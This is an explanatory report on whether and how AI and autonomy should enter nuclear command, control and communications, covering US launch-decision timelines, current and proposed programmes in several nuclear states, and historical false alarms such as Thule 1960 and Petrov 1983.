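# AI and Autonomy in Nuclear Command: Integration or Separation

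## What is nuclear command and control, and what would AI do in it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures by which leaders learn of a nuclear attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order. The United States last gave its system a major upgrade in the 1980s, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), and is now replacing much of it, from warning satellites and airborne command posts to missiles, submarines and bombers. In the new system, artificial intelligence (AI) could sort warning data, draft options for a president or route messages around damaged networks, and autonomous vehicles could carry the weapons. Supporters of integration expect better warning, more time to think and a deterrent that is harder to destroy.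 Supporters of separation, which some authors call segregation, want technical, organisational or legal barriers between AI and nuclear weapons because they fear error, escalation and the loss of human control.

The American nuclear command and control system grew piece by piece, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. All of them have to work during and after an attack on the country. The Pentagon groups their work under five functions. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning produces the war plans. Decision-making covers the consultation before an order, and force direction covers carrying out the order or calling a halt. Force management is the routine work of training crews and maintaining weapons. Public debate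 about AI tends to focus on a few minutes of decision-making, though software could help with much of the work in the other four functions.

### One suspected attack

The United States built much of its nuclear command and control system to respond to a large Russian attack with land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of keeping missiles ready for prompt launch, reconstructed that response in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), giving a time for every step. His account is unofficial, and the government classifies much of the real procedure.

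| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' exhaust |
| By 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | A senior commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
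| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode on US territory |

Warning teams work at several sites, mainly NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. They report no, medium or high confidence, and medium is enough to bring in the president. Radar provides physically different evidence from a satellite's heat reading, but in Blair's sequence it arrives only after the president has begun to hear options. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra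 and Reiner, 2025) describes a stricter rule, under which the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and public sources don't establish which is closer to practice.

The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the options and the likely consequences of each (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and makes a recommendation. About a dozen other senior officials may be on the line. Blair notes that some fail to connect in time during exercises and real events, and that those who do connect only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers may question its legality, but the Service expects such questions to lead more often to consultation, and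 perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal.

The president can pick from prepared war plans, which an aide carries in a briefcase, or ask STRATCOM for an alternative if there is time. The president then gives officers at the Pentagon codes from a personal card, which only confirm his or her identity. The message to the crews is about half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and a second set of codes that crews check against their own. Lewis writes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the warning turns out to have been false.

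Estimates of how much of the half hour the president has to decide vary. Blair's sequence leaves about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it below ten. Lewis, who accounts for the time needed to establish that an attack is real, allows two or three at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, subtracts the time crews need to launch, which is two minutes for silos and twelve for submarines. That leaves at most 28 minutes for warning and decision together with silos, and 18 with submarines. All of these estimates leave little room for delay. If the president took twelve minutes instead of Blair's seven, the first American missiles would leave their silos just as the first Russian warheads arrived.

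An attack could arrive in less than half an hour. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair wrote that the procedure on paper allows enough time to detect an attack, confer and send an order, but he put the flight time of a missile launched from a submarine near the US coast at 15 minutes. In his timeline, the president has not yet given an order at minute 15.

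*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes the president and advisers going back and forth between working out what is happening and weighing what to do, rather than following a fixed sequence. A launch is one possible result, with no presumption in its favour. The study traces most of the time pressure to missiles in silos, which cannot move out of the way. Bombers can take off, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find, which is why Blair's timeline can have submarines start firing at minute 35, after the Russian warheads have landed. Several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch before impact. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the nuclear forces or their command system the most dangerous but least likely of the cases they consider; in a regional war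 that turned nuclear, a president might have hours or days. The value of a minute saved by software therefore depends heavily on which case is being considered.

Other states' systems differ, and the American timeline of minutes does not apply to them. Saltini and colleagues describe a Russian system similar in size and age to the American one, and a simpler Chinese system with less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan place authority in bodies under their prime ministers and keep command hubs close to the seat of government, which raises the worry that one strike could disable them.

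### Always and never

US officials want this system to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, whatever the state of the network, and never go off by accident or without that order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought political authorities had asked the military commands to do the impossible.

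The demands conflict because most safeguards add a condition that must be met before a weapon can fire, and each condition can fail to be met when a launch is ordered. Unlock codes, for example, prevent a crew that does not hold them from firing its missiles on its own initiative, but they also prevent a crew that has survived an attack and lost contact with its commanders from firing, unless the codes reach it by some other route.

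The same is true of warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two independent sensors each miss a real attack 2% of the time and each raise a false alarm 1% of the time. If officers act only when both sensors report an attack, false alarms drop to 0.01%, but the chance of missing a real attack rises to about 4%. If officers act when either sensor reports an attack, the chance of a miss drops to 0.04%, but false alarms rise to about 2%. Switching between these rules lowers one risk but raises the other, so reducing both takes a better sensor or a better way of reading the sensors.

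Chambers and colleagues describe the two errors from the president's perspective. In one, the president orders an unjustified strike because of false or thin information. In the other, the president hesitates over a sound warning and gives the order too late. They think a massive launch in response to a nonexistent attack is extremely unlikely, partly because officers have recognised every past false warning before the president had to make a decision. They worry more about a misreading during a real war. Blair's evidence is less reassuring on one point, because he knew personally of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

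Launch on warning means firing silo missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive. It makes retaliation with those missiles more certain but a mistaken warning far more dangerous. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, denounced it in the *Washington Post*.

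Some measures serve both demands. Chambers and colleagues give the example of "one-point safe" warheads, in which an accidental explosion at a single point in the conventional charge does not set off a nuclear one. This design change cut the risk of accidents and also improved military effectiveness. Forces that can survive an attack also serve both demands, since a president who could still retaliate afterward has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

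### Stability

Survivable forces are also the basis of strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons in peacetime. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, describe stability in a crisis as a situation in which rivals deter each other and neither has a rational reason to escalate to nuclear use.

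The incentive is removed mainly by second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its second strike can wait out an ambiguous signal, and its rival, expecting retaliation, has little to gain from attacking. Submarines provide much of this assurance today, but only if someone can still send them an order, so the command system is also part of the second strike. An attacker might target command posts and communication links instead of missiles. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president who believes the network is about to fail has a reason to order a launch early, even if the submarines are safe.

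### People, loops and kinds of software

Writers on automation describe human authority by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

The American launch sequence has people in the loop at several points, from the warning teams to the crews. If software instead sent the launch order two minutes after a high-confidence warning unless an officer pressed a key to prevent it, that officer would be on the loop. Without the key, the officer would be out of the loop. These terms describe who can permit or prevent an action, but not how much that person knows or can check, which is where the dispute about the meaning of human control begins.

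The software also comes in different kinds. Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. Saltini and colleagues describe one nuclear use already in place, in which the warning system automatically generates an alert when sensor readings, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, pass a preset threshold. An engineer with the code and the readings can in principle work out exactly why the system generated the alert.

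Machine learning software learns from examples instead of following written instructions. In training, as Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until they capture patterns in the data. In use, it applies those parameters to new data. A nuclear command system could use it to combine satellite and radar readings and identify a real launch. Lin stresses that a person who inspects the parameters generally cannot translate them into rules that anyone could understand. He adds that learned patterns are correlations, which do not by themselves explain why something is happening, and that users can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against independently established facts, but there is no such record for real nuclear attacks.

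A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model trained on text that can write, reason and advise in ordinary language. An intelligence officer might use one to summarise a thousand reports on a rival's forces before a briefing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, expects the output of such tools to end up in assessments relevant to nuclear planning, sometimes without anyone saying so.

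Autonomy refers to what a system does without a person directing it, whatever software it runs on. A nuclear-armed uncrewed submarine that chose its own route to a target would be autonomous. Autonomy doesn't require AI, because a few lines of ordinary code with no machine learning could launch a missile while nobody watched. A very advanced LLM, meanwhile, might have no autonomy and only write a paragraph for a colonel to read.

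Proposals for AI in NC3 cover almost every stage of the attack described above. Saltini and colleagues expect its main roles to be warning and decision support. In the early minutes, AI could merge data from many sensors and help separate warheads from decoys. While the president deliberates, it could generate courses of action and revise target lists as new intelligence comes in. Once the president gives an order, it could find a working path through a network under attack faster than any human operator. Most of Lin's examples are tasks done long before a crisis. They include predicting which missile part is about to fail, plotting the best flight path for a cruise missile, and flagging worrying items in the records of people with access to nuclear weapons for a human to review.

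### Three choices that the word "integration" runs together

People use "integration" for at least three decisions, and a government could answer each of them differently.

Putting AI in nuclear command would mean using it for warning, planning, advising or transmitting orders. These are the tasks through which leaders reach and communicate a decision about using nuclear weapons.

Autonomy in delivery vehicles concerns what carries the warhead after someone has given an order. A president could order an attack with no AI anywhere in the command system, and an uncrewed aircraft or torpedo could then carry it out. Ballistic missiles already fly without a crew, but an autonomous vehicle also controls such things as its route, how it evades defences, and perhaps how long it waits.

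Nuclear and conventional networks can be joined without AI. Nuclear and conventional forces are said to be entangled when they share sensors, communication links, bases or weapons. Saltini and colleagues cite a US government audit which found that most American NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions. This sharing is dangerous because an attack on a conventional target can also harm nuclear forces. For example, if a nuclear warning satellite also detects conventional missiles, a rival who blinds it to win a conventional battle damages the nuclear warning system too, whether or not they meant to.

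A government might therefore ban AI from its command posts and still build a nuclear torpedo that steers itself. Another might keep a crew aboard every bomber and submarine but send its nuclear orders over the same satellites that carry its army's routine communications.

### Four positions on AI inside command

On the narrower question of AI inside nuclear command, views run from a complete ban to automatic launch, with two positions in between.

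A complete ban would exclude all machine learning, including LLMs, from NC3, but could allow rule-based software. Its supporters have to say where NC3 ends. Lin observes that the staff who write reports about nuclear weapons almost certainly use word processors that autocomplete their phrases, a use of AI in nuclear command that he calls entirely uncontroversial.

Others would allow AI only for supporting tasks, which people do ahead of a crisis or away from it, with time to check the results. These include maintenance, personnel screening and route planning. In Blair's half hour, AI would have no part in reading the sensors, advising the president or sending the order, although it might have helped prepare some of the plans in the briefcase months earlier.

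A more permissive position accepts AI in warning and decision support but reserves the launch for humans. Software could help classify the satellite's reading in the first minute, estimate the confidence level by the fourth, and have options and casualty estimates ready when the briefing starts. The president would still decide, and officers and crews would still authenticate and carry out the order. General Anthony Cotton took this position in 2025 as commander of STRATCOM. Saltini and colleagues report that he called AI central to modernising data processing and decision support, and said that human judgement would remain the final authority.

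Automated retaliation, at the far end of the range, uses a system that launches nuclear weapons, or gives an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch them, when preset conditions are met. The officer could still decline. The conditions might be nuclear explosions on home territory combined with a loss of contact with the national leadership. Leaders might leave the system running at all times or switch it on only in a crisis. It doesn't need machine learning, since a short list of fixed rules would be enough, but it would involve AI if its designers used a trained model to judge whether the conditions had been met.

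## How much automation do nuclear forces already use?

Whichever of those positions a government prefers, its command system already uses computers. American warning has depended on them since the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. In September 1949 a US Air Force plane collected radioactive debris from the air east of Kamchatka that only an atomic explosion could explain. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which was founded to work on the response, describes SAGE as the country's first air defence system.

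According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, SAGE linked 23 sites across the United States and Canada. Each site had two computers, so one could take over from the other. The computers processed radar data and weather reports and coordinated the weapons, while technicians managed interceptions from consoles. SAGE became fully operational only in 1963, by which time the main Soviet threat had moved from bombers to missiles, but some sites stayed in service until 1982.

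Next came radars built to detect missiles. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), dates work on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with sites in Alaska, Greenland and England, to 1957–1967. By 1970, satellites with infrared sensors had begun to watch for launches worldwide. Around 1980, the Air Force added radars facing the oceans to detect missiles launched from submarines. These were phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, and a computer has to control every movement of the beam.

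Computers also helped carry orders. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with electronic locks. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept command aircraft in the air in case an attack destroyed the posts on the ground. The E-6B, which replaced those aircraft, can send launch commands to missiles in their silos if the ground network fails. No one in the missile field then has to turn a key, but a crew aboard the aircraft still has to act.

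American planners separated sensing from launching. According to Hays, NORAD detected and assessed attacks while Strategic Air Command carried out any response, which was meant to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. Planners also required confirmation from two kinds of sensor. After a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, the Pentagon issued guidance recommending two independent sources that work on different physical principles. Hays adds that a reading from the current infrared satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president. If so, the two-sensor rule and Blair's timeline may be compatible, because one sensor can start the process and the second raises confidence in the warning.

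Separating nuclear weapons from computers would therefore mean dismantling a system about seventy years old. The question now is which further tasks software should take on, and whether that software should learn from data.

### What the United States has disclosed

Public statements about nuclear AI often do not distinguish equipment in use from equipment that someone wants to buy. Below, "fielded" means in service. "Funded" means a government is paying for development but has not shown the result in use. "Proposed" covers requests and stated wishes, and "alleged" covers claims that the government concerned has not confirmed.

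Nuclear forces mostly use older forms of automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes today's American warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the data. The large radars now have digital signal processing and greater sensitivity, but neither these upgrades nor the detection and tracking requires machine learning.

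The Congressional Budget Office put the ten-year cost of operating and modernising all US nuclear forces at $946 billion, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports, though that figure covers missiles, submarines and bombers as well as NC3. Hays lists the main NC3 programmes, all of them funded:

- New infrared warning satellites, with a ground system called FORGE to process and combine their data.
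- Layers of smaller tracking satellites in several orbits, so that an enemy cannot blind the network by destroying a few.
- Evolved Strategic Satcom, which is to replace the current protected communications satellites by the 2030s and leaves room for machine learning later.
- A successor to the E-4B, the flying command post for the president and the secretary of defence, under a contract worth $13 billion.

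It is harder to establish how much AI these programmes contain. In early 2020 an engineer at Raytheon, the contractor for part of FORGE, told Fox News (*New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster*) that the company was building AI into it. One kind would compare incoming data with a database of known patterns. This is a contractor's description of a prototype from more than six years ago, so it should not count as evidence of what operators use now.

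The clearest case of machine learning for missile warning is software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. According to Agahi, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify likely missiles, so that operators can discard false tracks and concentrate on credible ones. The project is funded, but Agahi writes of what it could do "if successful", so there is no basis for calling it fielded.

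In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine." According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the system would merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It should show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The tools must handle a normal flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026).

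Those figures show that the office is worried about volume. A burst would carry roughly 170 to 250 times the normal flow, far more than a room of analysts could read as it came in. A five-second delay, though, is just over one per cent of the seven minutes that Blair's timeline gives the president. The time that could be saved is the time people spend reading and comparing, which is also when they catch mistakes.

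The request leaves the degree of human control open. Military Times reports that the alerts, each with a confidence score, should support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or fully automated workflows. They should also go directly to other machines as well as to screens. The buyer could choose the human role after the software is built, and change it later. The published terms refer to missile threats but not to nuclear command. But satellites collect the same data on an incoming missile whichever office uses it, and a successful prototype could go into production without a new competition. A tool bought for missile defence might therefore come to inform nuclear warning without a public decision to use it that way.

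In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was also making progress in using AI for NC3 cybersecurity. They gave no programme name or budget, and the United States would keep details of how it guards its nuclear networks secret.

### What Strategic Command says it wants

General Cotton gave the most concrete official account. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him as saying in autumn 2024 that his command was developing AI-enabled decision support tools, with humans leading. For example, if a president asked how to carry out a course of action, Cotton would currently have to promise an answer in a couple of hours. He wanted to be able to return with options in a couple of minutes. He also wanted faster intelligence products and a quicker view of the state of his own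 forces.

That example applies to a developing crisis or a limited war. In the half-hour attack, a planning job that takes two hours is useless. If software cut the job to minutes, a president could for the first time receive newly drafted options during the attack, with very little time for anyone to examine them. Cotton presented the change as an efficiency measure, but it could alter what a president is asked to decide under extreme pressure.

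In his March 2025 statement to the Senate, which Hays quotes, Cotton asked for data scientists and for computing platforms that work across several classification levels. Since the command still needs both, it is presumably at an early stage. Cotton also drew up a roadmap for NC3 technology, and a senator at an October 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) expected Cotton's successor to continue it. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 that successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration among the Pentagon's simultaneous modernisation efforts.

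Other officers have proposed narrower uses. At a 2025 symposium covered by TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested that AI could pick the fastest and most secure path for an order, because signals would be going "in 100 different directions" and a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using past data to predict faults and plan maintenance before systems fail. The panel's officers said that a human would always decide on nuclear use.

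| Function | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking missiles | US satellites and radars with semi-automated processing | Fielded |
| Rejecting false missile tracks | Northrop Grumman's machine learning for the Space Force | Funded; in development in 2024 |
| Fusing data on missile and space threats | The Defense Innovation Unit's synthesis engine | Proposed, September 2026 |
| Defending NC3 networks | AI for cybersecurity | Funded, on Scharre and Depp's account; stage unknown |
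| Drafting options for leaders | STRATCOM's decision support tools | Funded, on Cotton's account; stage unknown |
| Routing orders through damaged networks | Neuman's suggestion | Proposed |
| Predicting equipment faults in NC3 | Rose's suggestion | Proposed |
| Releasing launch authority if leaders fall silent | Russia's Perimeter | Alleged to remain in service |

Most of the entries that involve machine learning sit below the top row, in development or on a wish list. This agrees with Scharre and Depp's judgement in War on the Rocks that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon. They think the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and note that it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. The Defense Innovation Unit's request came three months later, but it does not contradict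 them because its stated subject is missile and space threats in general. Nor does STRATCOM's enthusiasm, since a command can want a technology that its department has not prioritised. Their judgement is informed opinion, however, and classified programmes could make it wrong.

### The other nuclear states

Much less is public about other countries' systems. Russia has fielded a newer family of warning radars, Voronezh, and has been launching a new generation of infrared satellites since 2015. Both rely on ordinary computing to turn sensor readings into missile tracks. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Former Soviet officers have described Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system whose present condition is secret. Whether Russia uses machine learning for missile warning or to advise its leaders is unconfirmed. Because the Russian system is old, its engineers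 probably have the same trouble as the Americans connecting new software to old hardware.

China's simpler system would make AI easier to add, but that doesn't show that China has added it. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. US officials believe that China is moving towards the ability to launch on warning, which would make fast processing more valuable to it. They infer this from Chinese satellites, silos and exercises, so the claim remains an allegation. Outsiders have little evidence about AI in Chinese nuclear command beyond writings by Chinese military researchers and a public agreement with Washington in November 2024 on human control.

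Britain has hosted automated missile warning since the 1960s at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, one of the original warning radar sites, and the Americans have since upgraded that radar family with digital processing. The British deterrent consists of submarines, one of which is always on patrol, and France relies on submarines and aircraft. Neither country keeps missiles in silos that it would have to fire before an attack landed, so both have less reason than the United States to speed up warning. Neither has confirmed any machine learning in its nuclear command.

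India and Pakistan have both shown interest in military AI, but neither government has described the software its nuclear command uses, so almost nothing is publicly known about how automated their forces are. Missiles fired between them could arrive within minutes, which strengthens the argument for quick automated warning but would also leave hardly any time to discover that the warning was wrong.

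### Why officials want more

The question has come up now mainly because the equipment is ageing. Hays notes that many NC3 components began as analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. The E-4B, a version of an early Boeing 747, is increasingly hard to maintain. Machine learning needs digital data, so each replacement creates a place where designers could add it. Modernisation also creates some of the cybersecurity problems that AI is supposed to solve. Hays points out that analogue systems are not vulnerable to certain kinds of cyberattack, and that the connections between old and new parts give intruders new ways in.

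The growing volume of data is the best-supported of the official reasons for automation, because the new sensors exist or are on order and analysts have no prospect of reading everything they produce. General John Hyten, when he commanded STRATCOM, called the existing infrared satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The military has responded by spreading the work over many smaller satellites, which are harder to destroy as a group but send back far more readings, of uneven quality. Cotton complained in 2024 of terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor".

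The argument from shorter flight times is less straightforward. The 15-minute threat from submarines near the American coast dates from the Cold War. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which steer through the upper atmosphere, do not generally arrive sooner than a ballistic missile over the same long distance, but they fly lower, so ground radars detect them later. Hays also describes a gap to the south, where the United States closed radars in Texas and Georgia, and notes that in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit and could approach from that side. In these cases the warning time shrinks rather than the flight time. Better-placed sensors would address that directly, while software can only speed up the use of what the sensors detect.

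Admiral Correll raised a broader version of the same worry in an August 2026 speech, reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. He said that AI may help adversaries improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions. The threats he named were mostly aimed at information, satellites and communications. They give commanders a reason to want faster analysis across a whole war, not only when reading a nuclear warning.

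Commercial AI makes adoption easier. Military Times reports that Northrop Grumman partnered with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to add AI to air and missile defence, and that BAE and Scale AI have a similar partnership. According to TWZ, the Pentagon already uses AI for maintenance, logistics and monitoring domestic airspace. Officers who have such tools for conventional work will ask why nuclear forces should do without them.

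The bluntest reason given for considering AI is fear of rivals. Neuman told the 2025 symposium that if the United States did not consider AI, "then we're going to lose". He cited no foreign programme, and there is little public evidence of AI inside any country's nuclear command. Rivals may well have done more than they disclose. But each government faces the same secrecy about the others, and officials in Moscow or Beijing could cite the American plans to make the same argument with stronger documentary evidence.

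The main American warning and communications satellites have passed a formal certification process to show that they will perform exactly as intended, even under attack, and will add no error or ambiguity to nuclear command. Hays doubts that this method, designed for closed systems, can easily cover a changing mix of military satellites, commercial satellites and learning software. He reports that networks which may contribute to NC3 are going into service faster than anyone is working out how to certify them. The certification rules are classified, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a machine-learning tool would have to meet before its output reached a warning officer.

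## Would AI make nuclear warning and communications more reliable?

New software would join a warning system that already sends officers after many false leads. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published the figures in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. From January 1979 to June 1980, American duty officers held 147 conferences to judge whether something the sensors had picked up threatened North America. They held another 3,703 about routine detections and changes to the sensors. In total, they held about seven conferences a day, none of which concerned an actual attack.

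Officers had to hold so many because the infrared satellites identified launches by comparing each heat source with the signatures of known Soviet missiles, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Making the system less sensitive would have risked missing a launch. Machine learning might ease that trade-off by classifying the same data more accurately.

### The case for better software

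A launch produces several kinds of evidence, such as the heat of the exhaust, the length of the burn and the object's acceleration as it climbs. Rule-based software often tests each of these against a threshold. A trained model can weigh them together, so a bright spot that does not accelerate counts for less, even if it passes the brightness test. Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force appears to work this way. Agahi also suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. Satellites already did this in 1980, so AI would only make the comparison more accurate.

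Similar methods could detect a failing sensor. Agahi proposes software that looks for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and warns operators that the equipment may be faulty. An officer who had seen such a warning would have reason to doubt a later alarm from that sensor.

Both improvements could save time. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning could lower the risk of war by giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. In Blair's timeline, warning teams report their confidence by minute four. If software let them report two minutes sooner and the later steps moved up too, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. But the radars would still not detect the missiles until minute ten at the earliest, so the president would have only satellite evidence during the extra two minutes.

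*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors. NORAD used to keep these data in separate systems, and its operators can now assess threats faster. This is useful public evidence that such tools help in practice, but it comes from NORAD's own reports and concerns speed, not accuracy.

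Software might also give warning before a launch. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, expects AI to be useful for spotting launch preparations in satellite images. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that the same tools could reassure leaders that a rival is not preparing an attack, which would weaken the incentive to strike first.

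In communications, the aim is a network that automatically reroutes traffic around failures. Each relay reports which of its links still work, and when a satellite or ground station stops responding, software recalculates the routes to avoid it. Horowitz and colleagues suggest adding uncrewed aircraft that can stay up for long periods and replace lost satellites. A routing error would be less dangerous than a false alarm. Crews check an order's codes whatever route it took, so the error can delay or lose an order but should not be able to create one.

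The launch order probably has the least to gain from routing software, because it is short enough to send by every route at once. If five routes each had a 40% chance of surviving an attack (an illustrative figure) and failed independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one worked, and nobody would have to guess which. Routing software matters more for traffic that is too bulky to send by every route, such as sensor data and the president's conference call.

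Software can also respond to cyberattacks faster than people can. Ordinary security tools look for the signatures of known malicious programs. Horowitz and colleagues explain that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, can flag unusual activity even when it matches no known signature. A defensive system could then isolate the affected machine before an analyst had read the alert, although it might also cut off a healthy machine at a bad moment.

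These defences also give attackers more targets. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) point out that engineers protect sensitive computers by limiting their functions and inputs, or by physically isolating them from other networks. Autonomous software needs many functions and inputs, which makes those protections harder to apply. Avin and Amadae also expected attackers to use machine learning to search for vulnerabilities.

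### Alarms set off by real objects

Past false alarms are the best available test of these claims, and some began with a real object or a trick of the light. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) recounts that on 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting the United Nations in New York, which made an attack implausible, and officers soon recognised the report as false.

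A radar echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than an echo from any missile the radar could detect. Once engineers knew about the problem, they could deal with it using a simple rule. A model trained before the station opened would probably have had no moonrises in its training data, and might have made the same mistake.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system called Oko mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles and reported five American launches. The duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a malfunction. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024), he was suspicious because five missiles were so few and because ground radars had not detected them. Messmer adds that Petrov knew the system was new and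 relatively untested.

A better classifier might well have helped Petrov, since telling sunlight from a rocket's exhaust is a pattern recognition problem. But it would have needed examples of the unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the false alarm, and such a new satellite system would have recorded few. Petrov based his own doubts on the radars and the small number of missiles, not on the satellite's picture. Software could have checked the radars for him, but the small number of missiles suggested a false alarm only to someone with a view of how the United States would start a nuclear war.

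Two less famous incidents in Hart and Goldwater's report suit machine learning better. In October 1979 an American coastal radar mistook part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit for a missile fired from a submarine. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and the projected path of one looked unusual enough to worry NORAD. Space debris and test launches are common, so a model could learn from many earlier examples.

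In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket in flight, but the radar crews thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from northern Norway to study the aurora. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before the rocket's path showed that it was no threat to Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. A program that searched launch notices for a match could have explained the rocket in seconds if someone had entered the notice, but so could a telephone call.

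### Alarms created by the computers

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon falsely showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. Engineers could not reproduce the fault. This account corrects the usual explanation, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, and the sensors reported no launches.

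Because of one such mistake, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning President Carter about 2,200 incoming missiles when he learned the alarm was false. The Archive places this episode in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, told the story and blamed exercise tapes, which fits November. But Brzezinski's telephone rang at three in the morning, which fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m.

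A trained model might have made the 1979 false alarm more convincing. No real attack has ever provided training data, so designers would have to train the model on simulated attacks, and the screens in 1979 showed a simulated attack. Separate equipment for testing would have been a better safeguard, but NORAD had already asked for it and failed to get the money.

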